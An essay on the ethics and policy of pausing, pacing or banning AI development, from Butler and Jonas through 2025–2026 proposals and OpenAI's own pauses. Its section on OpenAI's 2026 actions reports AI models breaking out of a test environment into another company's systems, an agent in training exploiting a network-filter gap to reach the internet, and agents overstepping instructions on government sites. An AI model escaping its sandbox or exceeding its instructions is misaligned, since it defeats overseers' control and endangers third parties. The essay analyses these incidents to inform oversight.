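# Precautionary restraint on artificial intelligence and androids: how much caution the benefits leave room for

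## The question and the older debate behind it

Precautionary restraint on artificial intelligence (AI) means slowing, limiting or halting the development of AI or humanlike robots because they might do serious harm, even though nobody yet knows how likely that harm is. The decision is ethically difficult because lives may depend on it either way. Developers who proceed with too little caution may cause an irreversible disaster, but if governments or companies hold the technology back for too long, people may die of diseases it would have helped to cure.

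Suppose that an AI system could lead researchers to a treatment for a disease that kills 500,000 people a year. A halt that delays the treatment by two years would then allow up to a million deaths that the treatment could have prevented. Suppose also that the system might permanently escape human control if its developers release it before they understand it. That would harm the patients along with everyone else, and no later treatment would make up for it.

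Precaution is action against a possible serious harm before anyone knows how likely the harm is, such as more safety research or stricter testing. Restraint is a narrower term for a deliberate limit on how fast or how far people develop or use a technology, whether through a ban, a temporary halt or a slower schedule. A catastrophe, in this debate, is an irreversible disaster on the scale of civilisation, up to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over AI. A fatal driverless car crash is a serious harm, but it is far too small to count as a catastrophe in this sense. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, so the label passes to new models as the field advances. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers and users intend.

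Tasioulas, in *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, uses a UNESCO report's four features of a robot: it moves, it senses and acts on its surroundings, it communicates, and it has some capacity to act without direct outside control. A humanoid robot has a human body plan, with a trunk, arms and usually legs, even if nobody would mistake it for a person. An android is designed to look and behave like a human being. A two-legged warehouse machine with a bare metal head is therefore a humanoid robot but not an android, although older writers use "android" loosely for any humanlike artificial agent. These distinctions matter because a frontier model can be dangerous without a body, while an android might raise moral questions because it resembles people, even if its software had limited abilities.

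Tasioulas notes that for most of history robots existed only in the imagination, where they either freed humanity from illness and drudgery or enslaved it. The argument about whether to stop them also began before any were built.

### Stopping while it is still possible

Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), which drew on his earlier newspaper articles about machines, describes a country whose people had destroyed their advanced machinery. The treatise that led them to do so argues from evolution. The earth was once a hot, lifeless globe, and an observer at that time would have denied that consciousness could ever arise on it. Since consciousness did arise, the fact that machines have little of it now does not guarantee that they won't have more later. The treatise concedes that existing machines are harmless in themselves, but it warns of "the extraordinary rapidity with which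 they are becoming something very different" and concludes that people should destroy the most advanced ones while they still can.

In many later arguments for restraint, as in this one, people must give up something useful today to prevent a future harm while they still can. Butler also depicted the losses that restraint could bring. In the novel, a civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" halves the population. The anti-machinists win with the help of newly invented weapons, then wreck the complicated machines and burn the books on mechanics. They spare some simple appliances only because the Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion object to carrying the new principles to their logical end. The joke contains a real objection, that an argument from the mere possibility of harm has no natural stopping point and applies to a watch as well as to a steam engine.

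A century later, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1972) tried to explain in *Technology and Responsibility* why modern technology calls for a new kind of caution. He argued that earlier ethics assumed human nature was fixed. It also treated what people did to nature as morally neutral, because nature seemed too large for them to damage. It located the good or bad of an action close to the action itself, among people who shared the same place and time, as in the maxim "Love thy neighbor as thyself." No one needed scientific knowledge to follow this ethics, and no one blamed a well-meaning person for remote effects.

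Technology removed those limits. Its effects now reach across the planet and far into the future, and many are irreversible. They also accumulate, so each generation faces a new situation in which past experience offers little guidance. People therefore have a duty to know the consequences of their actions, but Jonas held that they cannot fully meet it, because their ability to predict lags behind the technical knowledge that gives them their power. Where they cannot know, he thought they must admit their ignorance and restrain themselves accordingly, and that this was a task for public policy more than for private conscience.

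Jonas turned the diagnosis into a rule in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. He argued that when forecasts conflict and the stakes are this high, decision-makers should heed the prophecy of doom before the prophecy of bliss. He considered fear useful here because people often discover what they value by imagining its loss. *The Ethics of Responsibility* (Theis, 2019) summarises the underlying principle as acting so that the effects of one's conduct are compatible with the permanence of true life on earth. The case for the rule is that a society that wrongly ignores a hopeful forecast may still obtain the improvement later, while one that wrongly ignores a forecast of ruin may not survive.

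This argument is strong, but it has two weaknesses. The rule needs some test of which prophecies deserve a hearing, because anyone can invent a disaster. The forecasters' record is also hard to check. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," Jonas wrote in a passage quoted in *technology philosophy and faith*, a review in the Claremont Review of Books, and he thought it unjust to mock alarmists when things turn out well. That is fair, but when a disaster fails to arrive, it is hard to tell whether the warning worked or was wrong from the start.

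### The problem of timing

Jonas was concerned with which forecast to act on, and David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, with when anyone can act at all. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) he began from two conditions for avoiding a technology's unwanted effects: people must know that it has or will have those effects, and they must be able to change it. The two conditions rarely hold at the same time. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what the change should be. Later the effects are plain, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how people and institutions have by then adjusted their behaviour around the technology, and how groups with an interest in keeping it obstruct control.

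The private car is a familiar example. When there were few cars, a town could easily have kept them out, but no one could have foreseen what they would do to air, streets and housing. By the time those effects were visible, jobs and whole suburbs depended on driving.

This dilemma counts against waiting for proof of harm, since proof tends to arrive when control has become expensive. It counts equally against confident early bans, since the people who impose them know little about what they are banning. Regulators also cannot simply wait for knowledge to accumulate, because some of it comes only from using the technology. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by scaling up a technology, which risks irreversible harm, from learning by letting time pass, which delays the gains.

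Collingridge advised keeping decisions corrigible, which means preferring options that people can easily reverse if they prove mistaken. His work remains a reference point, and Genus and Stirling review it in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* in light of current concerns about accountability and the role of experts in technology policy. Collingridge's advice is sensible for most technologies. It is least helpful for a technology whose worst failure would be sudden and final, because it would then be too late to correct the mistake.

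### Relinquishment and the reply to precaution

Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, applied the argument directly to robotics. Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had helped build the software of the early internet, so readers could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. He singled out robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering matter at the molecular scale) because their products, unlike bombs, might copy themselves, so that a single robot or organism could become many. He added that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, but that knowledge alone might be enough to misuse the newer technologies, so small groups could cause mass destruction.

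Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant ceasing to develop the technologies that are too dangerous and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He chose it after rejecting two alternatives. Escaping into space would abandon most of the people alive, and the danger might follow the rest. The other alternative was to build defensive shields, such as the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler's idea of a kind of immune system for the biosphere, which in Joy's view could itself malfunction and attack what it was meant to protect. His precedent for relinquishment was the United States' unilateral abandonment of biological weapons, followed by the international conventions of 1972 and 1993 on biological and chemical weapons.

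Joy acknowledged that a ban would be hard to verify. Verification becomes harder the more closely forbidden work resembles permitted work, and these technologies do not divide neatly into military and commercial uses. Inspectors would therefore have to examine private companies on an unprecedented scale, which would reduce privacy and put trade secrets at risk.

He was less thorough about what patients would lose through relinquishment. He accepted that genetic engineering might soon bring treatments, perhaps cures, for most diseases, and he thought vitamin-enriched rice was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. But in weighing the losses, he wrote mainly about near immortality and material wealth, which are easier to give up than a cure for a child's illness. His forecasts also show how uncertain the basis for such a decision can be. He thought a breakthrough in molecular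 "assemblers", machines that could build almost any product atom by atom, was quite likely within twenty years, but nobody had built one by 2020. His forecast that computers would be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030 now looks much more accurate.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose optimism had prompted Joy's essay, replied within months in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that these developments were inevitable and that the right response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. If they are inevitable, permanent relinquishment cannot succeed. But inevitability is a much weaker objection to delay, since something bound to happen can still happen ten years later.

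A more systematic reply came out of a 2004 meeting of the Extropy Institute, an organisation devoted to human advancement through technology, where Kurzweil was a keynote participant. There Max More drew up seven rules for judging proposed restrictions, in *The Proactionary Principle*. He did not mention Joy, but criticised the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting under scientific uncertainty. More objected above all to versions that make innovators prove their products safe. He argued that because the freedom to innovate is valuable, those who want to restrict it must make their case. They must also count the opportunities lost through restriction, and treat risks from technology on the same footing as natural risks such as infection and famine. He accepted restrictions only where the possible harm is both severe and significantly probable, and only in proportion to that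 harm. The revised text, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), adds a requirement that decision-makers revisit each restriction once conditions may have changed.

More's most lasting contribution is pointing out that restriction also harms people. A regulator who blocks a harmful drug can point to the people it would have injured, but nobody can name the patients who die because a good drug came late. His historical claim, that wide use of the precautionary principle would have left humanity without chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays, is weaker. It may be true of a version that demands proof of harmlessness. It is much less plausible for the milder versions, which More himself distinguished, that apply only to serious or irreversible damage and call only for cost-effective measures.

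More's rules also become hard to apply when the harm is a catastrophe. *The Proactionary Principle* gives priority to immediate threats over distant ones, more certain threats over less certain ones, and irreversible effects over passing ones. A possible loss of control over AI is both uncertain and irreversible, so one of these rules lowers its priority and another raises it. He also preferred compensation and repair to prohibition, and praised the common law for making people liable for the injuries they cause. Liability works only if someone is left to sue and the defendant can pay. Joy had already cited David Forrest's analysis that strict liability, taken literally, would rule out developing nanotechnology, because no developer could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere.

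### Why AI is a hard case for all of them

The need to balance benefit against risk recurs throughout the history of technology, but Tasioulas observes that robots and AI present it in a new and potentially sweeping form. This is partly because both the harm and the benefit may be very large. It is also because the harm and the benefit seem most likely to occur in the same futures, a point the older literature only touches on.

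To compress decades of medical research into a few years, an AI system would have to understand biology better than most specialists, carry out long projects with little supervision, and find approaches that people had missed. Those abilities would also help someone to design a pathogen, and they would make a poorly aligned system hard to stop. A system that lacked them would be much less likely either to end civilisation or to transform medicine. Joy came close to this point when he wrote that "small, individually sensible advances" add up to great power and, with it, great danger.

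He also quoted, while condemning its author, a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, on one way the benefits of machines might lead to danger. In it, people hand decisions to machines because the machines decide better. Eventually the decisions become too complex for people to make, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. On this account, people lose control because the technology works so well, without any machine having to seize power.

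If the benefit and danger of AI both depend entirely on its becoming powerful enough to transform medicine, doubts about whether it will become that powerful are a poor argument for either side. Let *p* be the chance that it does, *B* the good it would then do if all went well, *q* the chance that such an AI would cause a catastrophe, and *L* the resulting loss. The expected benefit of going ahead is *p*(1 − *q*)*B* and the expected loss is *pqL*. Because *p* multiplies both, it does not affect which is larger. Lowering *p* from 50% to 5%, for example, makes both ten times smaller. The value of *p* does help determine whether the matter justifies the expense of enforcing any restraint, but the comparison between benefit and loss depends on *q*, *B*, *L* and whether *q* would fall if developers took more time.

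The connection is probably not perfect. A narrow program that predicts the shapes of proteins may help medicine greatly without being able to run anything by itself, and a fairly weak system might still do great damage if misused. Where people can separate the useful capability from the dangerous one, much of the dilemma goes away. Joy doubted that they could do so for the technologies he feared.

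Where they cannot, each of the older positions needs amending. Jonas's asymmetry depends on a society that forgoes bliss staying roughly where it is, but for some people who are ill now, a delayed cure would come too late. More's preference for addressing known threats over hypothetical ones settles less than it appears to, because although deaths from disease are known, the claim that AI would prevent them is as much a forecast as the claim that it would cause a catastrophe. Collingridge's dilemma becomes more severe, because a technology that quickly brings large benefits will also quickly gain defenders.

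Anyone judging a proposal for restraint therefore has to establish first what it would limit, for how long, and what would end it. They then have to choose a rule for deciding when nobody knows the odds, assess the evidence of danger, estimate the benefits that delay would postpone, and review the record of earlier delays. They need all of this before they can calculate how much risk those benefits might justify, and ask what the extra time would achieve and whether the restraint would hold. The same steps apply to androids, though both the dangers and the benefits may be quite different.

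## Saying what would be restrained, for how long, and what would end it

People who want to slow down AI may have very different things in mind. In autumn 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, stopped training its most capable models for eleven days while it closed a security gap. A year earlier, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, drafted an international agreement that could hold back more capable models everywhere for decades. A good argument about one may have little bearing on the other.

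Besides a proposal's limits, length and end, a reader needs to know whom it binds and what starts it.

The limit may fall on research, training, release or use. Research yields new methods, and training applies them with large amounts of computing power to produce a particular model. A model can do harm well before its public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates research, use by the company's own staff and release to the public, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), staff use the model for everyday work in the middle stage, when it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. A law that covered only public release would not apply until after that stage.

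Most of the common names for restraint indicate how it ends. A ban has no planned end. A moratorium lasts until a stated condition holds, and a pause lasts for a fixed or short time. Pacing means developers keep working, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. People use these words loosely, so a proposal's terms are a more reliable guide than its title.

### From six months to an open-ended halt

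In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter whose signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted developers and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The pause, which the laboratories did not adopt, would have let the public keep using existing models and researchers keep training weaker ones.

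The signatories gave a minimum length for the pause but no test for whether training should resume. If the protocols had been half-written after six months, the laboratories could have claimed to have done what the letter asked while the signatories claimed the work was unfinished.

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, by contrast, sets conditions but no dates. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, described the statement as a call for a global ban, unlike the temporary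 pause of 2023. Under the definitions above, the prohibition is a moratorium because it would end once both conditions were met.

The second condition is unusual. Superintelligence could remain prohibited even if scientists agreed that it was safe, because the public would still have to want it. That may be right for a technology that would affect everybody, but the statement does not specify which public must agree or how to measure its agreement. It also does not specify which work counts as developing superintelligence, and laboratories are unlikely to give that label to the next models they train. These gaps matter little because the statement is a declaration of principle, but a government that wanted to enforce it would have to fill them.

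### What an enforceable halt would cover

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from MIRI, shows how much detail it takes to specify a restraint. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would try to bring in every other country. The coalition would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations in total. These operations are the basic arithmetic steps that computer chips carry out. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and could do smaller ones freely.

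Scher and colleagues estimate that training two existing models, the Chinese DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about four and five times the permitted maximum, respectively. The agreement would therefore stop companies from training new models at a scale they had already reached by 2025, although people could keep using the old ones. It would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to far more than the largest companies.

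The draft also restricts some research, because a limit on computing power weakens as methods improve. Suppose better methods double what developers can get out of each operation every year. After five years, a run at the 10²⁴ limit would achieve as much as a run 32 times larger would have at the start. The coalition could lower the limit each year, or it could try to stop people from finding the better methods. The second option requires governments to restrict what scientists may work on, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

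Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last until the critical problems of alignment are solved, which could take decades. They acknowledge that it would sacrifice beneficial AI capabilities and the American lead, impose costs on industry and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They think the halt is worth these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable.

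Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the same institute, start from a much stronger premise. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with anything like current techniques and understanding. They therefore call for a worldwide stop. They suggest that nobody should hold more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that publishing research into more powerful AI techniques should be illegal. They set no end date, but their premise implies that the ban could end if scientists came to understand AI far better.

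The two proposals would restrict much the same things, but critics who treat them as one overlook a difference in their arguments. Showing that extinction is far from certain would answer Yudkowsky and Soares, but not Scher and colleagues, whose case requires only a one-in-ten chance of extinction.

### Pacing instead of halting

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants developers to slow down without stopping. In June 2026, he called for mandatory testing of advanced models and for government power to block dangerous ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). These measures would limit what companies may do with a finished model. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. He wrote that even then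 "progress will still seem fast".

Amodei's plan has three steps, each binding more people than the last. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so that they could check its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help, because some forms of coordination may be legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in this order.

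In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei added an early outline for legislation based on five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside the company. The law would also cap the speed of development to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over building their own successors, and it would pace frontier development as a whole.

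He also opposes "stopping or pausing AI development", which he considers infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Pacing allows the benefits to continue and requires less of governments than a worldwide halt, but it is harder to observe. An inspector can see whether a company has stopped training, but to see whether it has slowed down, she needs to know how fast it would otherwise have gone. A company could keep to its existing schedule and call that pacing. Amodei partly addresses this problem by putting evaluators inside companies, where they could at least learn what the schedule had been. His own position also calls for some caution, because he runs one of the leading companies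 and expects coordinated pacing to preserve its commercial advantage. Still, the step he took first burdens his own company and gives outsiders a chance to detect whether it breaks its word.

OpenAI has endorsed the general idea, promising in a policy statement to advocate international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), the company listed pacing among its aims and promised concrete proposals soon. There is little to assess until a company says how much slower it would go and who would have to follow.

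### What OpenAI has already done

OpenAI halted parts of its own work several times in 2026. In July its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let each kind of work resume once that work met new security requirements.

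OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued, while the largest planned runs remained on hold after the two weeks.

The second cause of this slowdown was a rule that the company had written in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the public release of a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards even during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for the cyberattack abilities of Astra, a model it was preparing. It would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as Axios'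 *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. By 1 September, after gathering more evidence, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

The two-week pause ended, but some of the slowing continued. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring needs computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. Because that demand is ongoing, the August measures were partly a pause and partly pacing.

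A second pause began in September. An AI agent in training was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, but on 20 September it found a gap in the network filters and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run after two and a half hours. The company later extended the halt to all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the halt was to last until OpenAI had confirmed the repair and done more red-teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses). Work resumed on 1 October, after engineers had added blocks in two independent layers of the network.

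OpenAI attributed the pause to the network gap, but Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, connected it with the company's disclosure, a few hours earlier, that its agents had overstepped their instructions on government websites over the summer. The difference matters for judging whether the pause achieved its purpose, because new network blocks do not by themselves stop an agent from overstepping its instructions.

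In the same week, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told reporters that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, explains that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this ability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI restrained the model's release without announcing for how long, and never needed to lift the restraint because a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

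OpenAI has also restrained only the use of a model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how OpenAI staff trying out a model built for long tasks saw failures that existing tests had missed. The company withdrew their access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

The table compares these pauses with the public proposals. If the halt in the MIRI draft lasted twenty years, it would be more than 600 times as long as OpenAI's pause in September.

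| Proposal or action | What it limits | Whom it binds | What starts it | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories | Immediate start | At least six months | Passage of time, with no stated test |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not stated | Not stated | Open-ended | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
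| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ operations, some research, unmonitored chips | All countries, led by the US and China | An international agreement | Potentially decades | Solutions to the critical alignment problems |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Work towards superintelligence, unmonitored chips | Everyone | An international agreement | No date | By implication, a far better understanding of AI |
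| Amodei, September and November 2026 | Speed of improvement in frontier models | Anthropic first, then companies in democracies, then other countries | Voluntary commitments, then law | No overall end, but he hopes to gain a year or two | For each model, adequate safeguards that outside evaluators confirm |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | OpenAI | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
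| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | OpenAI | An agent's access to the live internet | Eleven days | Confirmed repair and further red-teaming |

### Exits that nobody can check

A halt with no exit condition may drag on because nobody has the authority or the nerve to end it, or it may end as soon as it becomes inconvenient. The wording of the condition also matters, as OpenAI's statements about September show. In the version Condon quotes, training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and an outsider cannot check a company's confidence. In the version IANS quotes, the company had to confirm a particular repair and complete further attacks on its own system, both of which an outsider with access could check.

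Developers can meet a precise condition without removing the deeper danger. OpenAI closed the gap in its network, but that did not explain why the agent had looked for one. The company seems to have understood this, since it said it expected to "hit pause" again. In August it put the largest training run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. That condition is closer to the root of the problem, but the company did not say how much evidence would be enough.

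Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes two functions that a system of restraint may need. "Red-lighting" stops further progress, while "green-lighting" approves the next step once it is safe enough. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, expects green-lighting to be harder to arrange between countries, because they might have to share algorithms and other secrets with the body that gives approval. A treaty could leave green-lighting for later, but if the halt did not last long, its members would soon need to settle how to do it. He also distinguishes stopping now from "building the brakes", which means acquiring the ability to stop in case stronger evidence of danger appears. Someone who thinks it is too early for a halt could still support building that ability. OpenAI has since built a small-scale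 version, a control system that cuts off the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

More's demand that decision-makers revisit every restriction suggests a partial remedy for bad exit conditions. A proposal can combine a condition with a review date and name the people who decide whether the condition holds. Companies are weakest on who decides. Many have published conditions for halting development, and METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists these among the shared features in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But the company that wants to proceed usually also judges whether it may. At OpenAI, an internal group makes recommendations and the leadership can reject them, under the oversight of a board committee. OpenAI can also change the rules as its models approach the limits. It was already rewriting its framework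 in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), although the changes it announced were towards more safeguards. The outside assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, who come from METR and three other organisations, could make such judgements easier to trust, provided they can publish their findings.

### Triggers that nobody can measure

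Some triggers are easy to observe. OpenAI's systems now stop a research job automatically when they detect that a model has reached the internet. A dangerous level of ability is much harder to establish, because a poor test result may mean only that the testers did not find the right tools or instructions. OpenAI took more than three weeks to go from being unable to rule out the Critical level to concluding that Astra had reached it.

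Whether developers pause during those weeks depends on how the rule is worded. They can continue while the evidence is unclear if the rule tells them to stop once a model is shown to be dangerous, but they have to wait if it tells them to stop unless they can rule the danger out. OpenAI followed the second rule for Astra, and later evidence supported that decision. The same rule could also hold back a harmless model for a long time, because it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability.

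The computing limits in the MIRI draft avoid this problem because inspectors can count chips and estimate operations. But those numbers are only a proxy for danger, and a less reliable one as methods improve. A rule that takes effect when superintelligence is close would target the danger more directly, but there is no agreed way to tell when that point has been reached.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) suggests doing without a trigger. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, so training would stop by default and continue only with good evidence. The difficulty would then be deciding what evidence is good enough, and OpenAI concedes that such documents cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations.

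### Objections aimed at the wrong proposal

The most common mistake in this debate may be to use an objection to a total ban against a short pause. Amodei's reasons for rejecting a halt show how easily this can happen. He writes of "stopping or pausing", but OpenAI had paused twice within the preceding four months, which shows that a single company can do so. His worry that authoritarian states would get ahead is a strong objection to a long halt that binds only democracies. It is a much weaker objection to an eleven-day pause to repair a network, and no objection to a halt that binds authoritarian states equally, if such a halt could be enforced. Amodei wants developers to hold a model back when something looks wrong, so he presumably means an industry-wide halt, which readers may miss if they quote the sentence on its own.

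The harm to patients also depends on how long the restraint lasts. In the earlier example, a disease kills 500,000 people a year. If each day of restraint delays the treatment by a day, eleven days would lead to about 15,000 additional deaths, six months to 250,000, and twenty years to ten million. Even eleven days would do serious harm on that assumption, but someone who cites the ten million deaths against an eleven-day pause overstates its harm by a factor of more than 600.

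Supporters of restraint can make the same mistake in reverse by citing OpenAI's pauses as support for a halt of several decades. Those pauses were short, voluntary and controlled by one company that could check its own computers. They are good evidence that developers can stop to fix a known fault, but very little evidence for a halt that long. Such a halt would have to bind rival states, and its supporters would have to justify an equally long delay in whatever treatments AI might bring.

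## Choosing a rule for deciding when the odds are unknown

If a government knew how likely an AI catastrophe was and how many deaths a delay would cause, it could calculate whether to adopt a proposal for restraint. For each policy, it would multiply the value of every possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. It would then choose the policy with the highest total. Economists call this maximising expected value.

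Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. "Knightian uncertainty" now usually means that people know the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. According to *Dark Speculation* (2025), with frontier AI people also cannot conceive of all the outcomes that matter.

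Without odds, a decision-maker needs some other rule, and the choice of rule can change the policy. In climate policy, for example, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) replaced expected utility with a rule for avoiding regret, the gap between how a choice turns out and how the best choice would have turned out. The paper's most robust policy ended carbon emissions by 2050, faster than a simple average of its models suggested.

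### What a precautionary principle says

The precautionary principle is the best-known family of rules for deciding when the odds are unknown. Each version specifies how bad the possible harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what people should then do. *The Precautionary Principle in the Context of Mobile Phone and Base Station Radiofrequency Exposures* calls these three parts the harm condition, the knowledge condition and the remedy.

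Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, quotes two standard versions of the principle. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference, applies to threats of serious or irreversible damage. Governments facing such a threat may not use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Statement, which participants in a 1998 conference issued, applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment. It calls for precautionary measures even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

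The Rio version of the precautionary principle only removes an excuse for inaction, while the Wingspread version requires action. In *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023) classify Wingspread as a strong version, under which the mere possibility of severe damage justifies measures whatever they cost. They add that versions differ in more than the burden of proof, for example in how forceful the measures must be. "Strong" and "weak" are therefore rough labels.

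The difference is large in practice. Suppose a company wants to train a model well beyond its current best, and experts disagree about whether the model could escape human control. Under the Rio version, the company could not cite that disagreement as a reason to skip cheap precautions. It might spend two weeks checking that its computers were isolated from the internet, then begin training. Under a strong version, it would first have to prove the model safe. But much of the evidence about a model comes from testing it, which is impossible before the model exists, so the company might be unable to begin.

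*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. It derives this duty from the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which it considers a general principle of international law. If this is right, governments may not use scientific doubt as a reason for doing nothing. But as *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) complains, the precautionary principle can offer little more guidance than "Do something!" The duty would not settle whether governments should require a two-week check or a halt of several decades.

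### When every option carries a danger

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002) and later work, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised the more serious objection that strong versions of the principle give no guidance because they prohibit the steps they require. Regulation and inaction both carry risks, so a rule against creating any risk of harm prohibits both.

Applied to AI, a strong version of the precautionary principle would forbid a company from training a powerful model, since the model might cause a catastrophe. It would also forbid a government from stopping the company, since patients might die without the treatments the model would have made possible. Sunstein thinks that when people find such a principle helpful, it is often because they are considering only one of the dangers.

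The charge is convincing against a rule that covers every harm, but weaker against one that covers only catastrophes, because a delayed treatment, however terrible for the patients, is usually not a catastrophe for civilisation. Supporters of the narrower rule still have to explain why a possible catastrophe should outweigh fewer but perhaps far more likely deaths. The best-known explanation uses a rule called maximin.

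### Choosing the least bad worst case

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls used it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where people choose principles for their society without knowing what position they will have in it. He did not recommend it for decisions in general. He thought it most suitable when three conditions hold together: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options.

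In 2006 another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, turned these conditions into what he called a core precautionary principle. He illustrated maximin with two options. Under option A, you either receive $100 or are shot. Under option B, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, B is the sensible choice, because an extra $50 is not worth the possibility of being shot. If you knew the chance of being shot was one in ten million, you might reasonably choose A.

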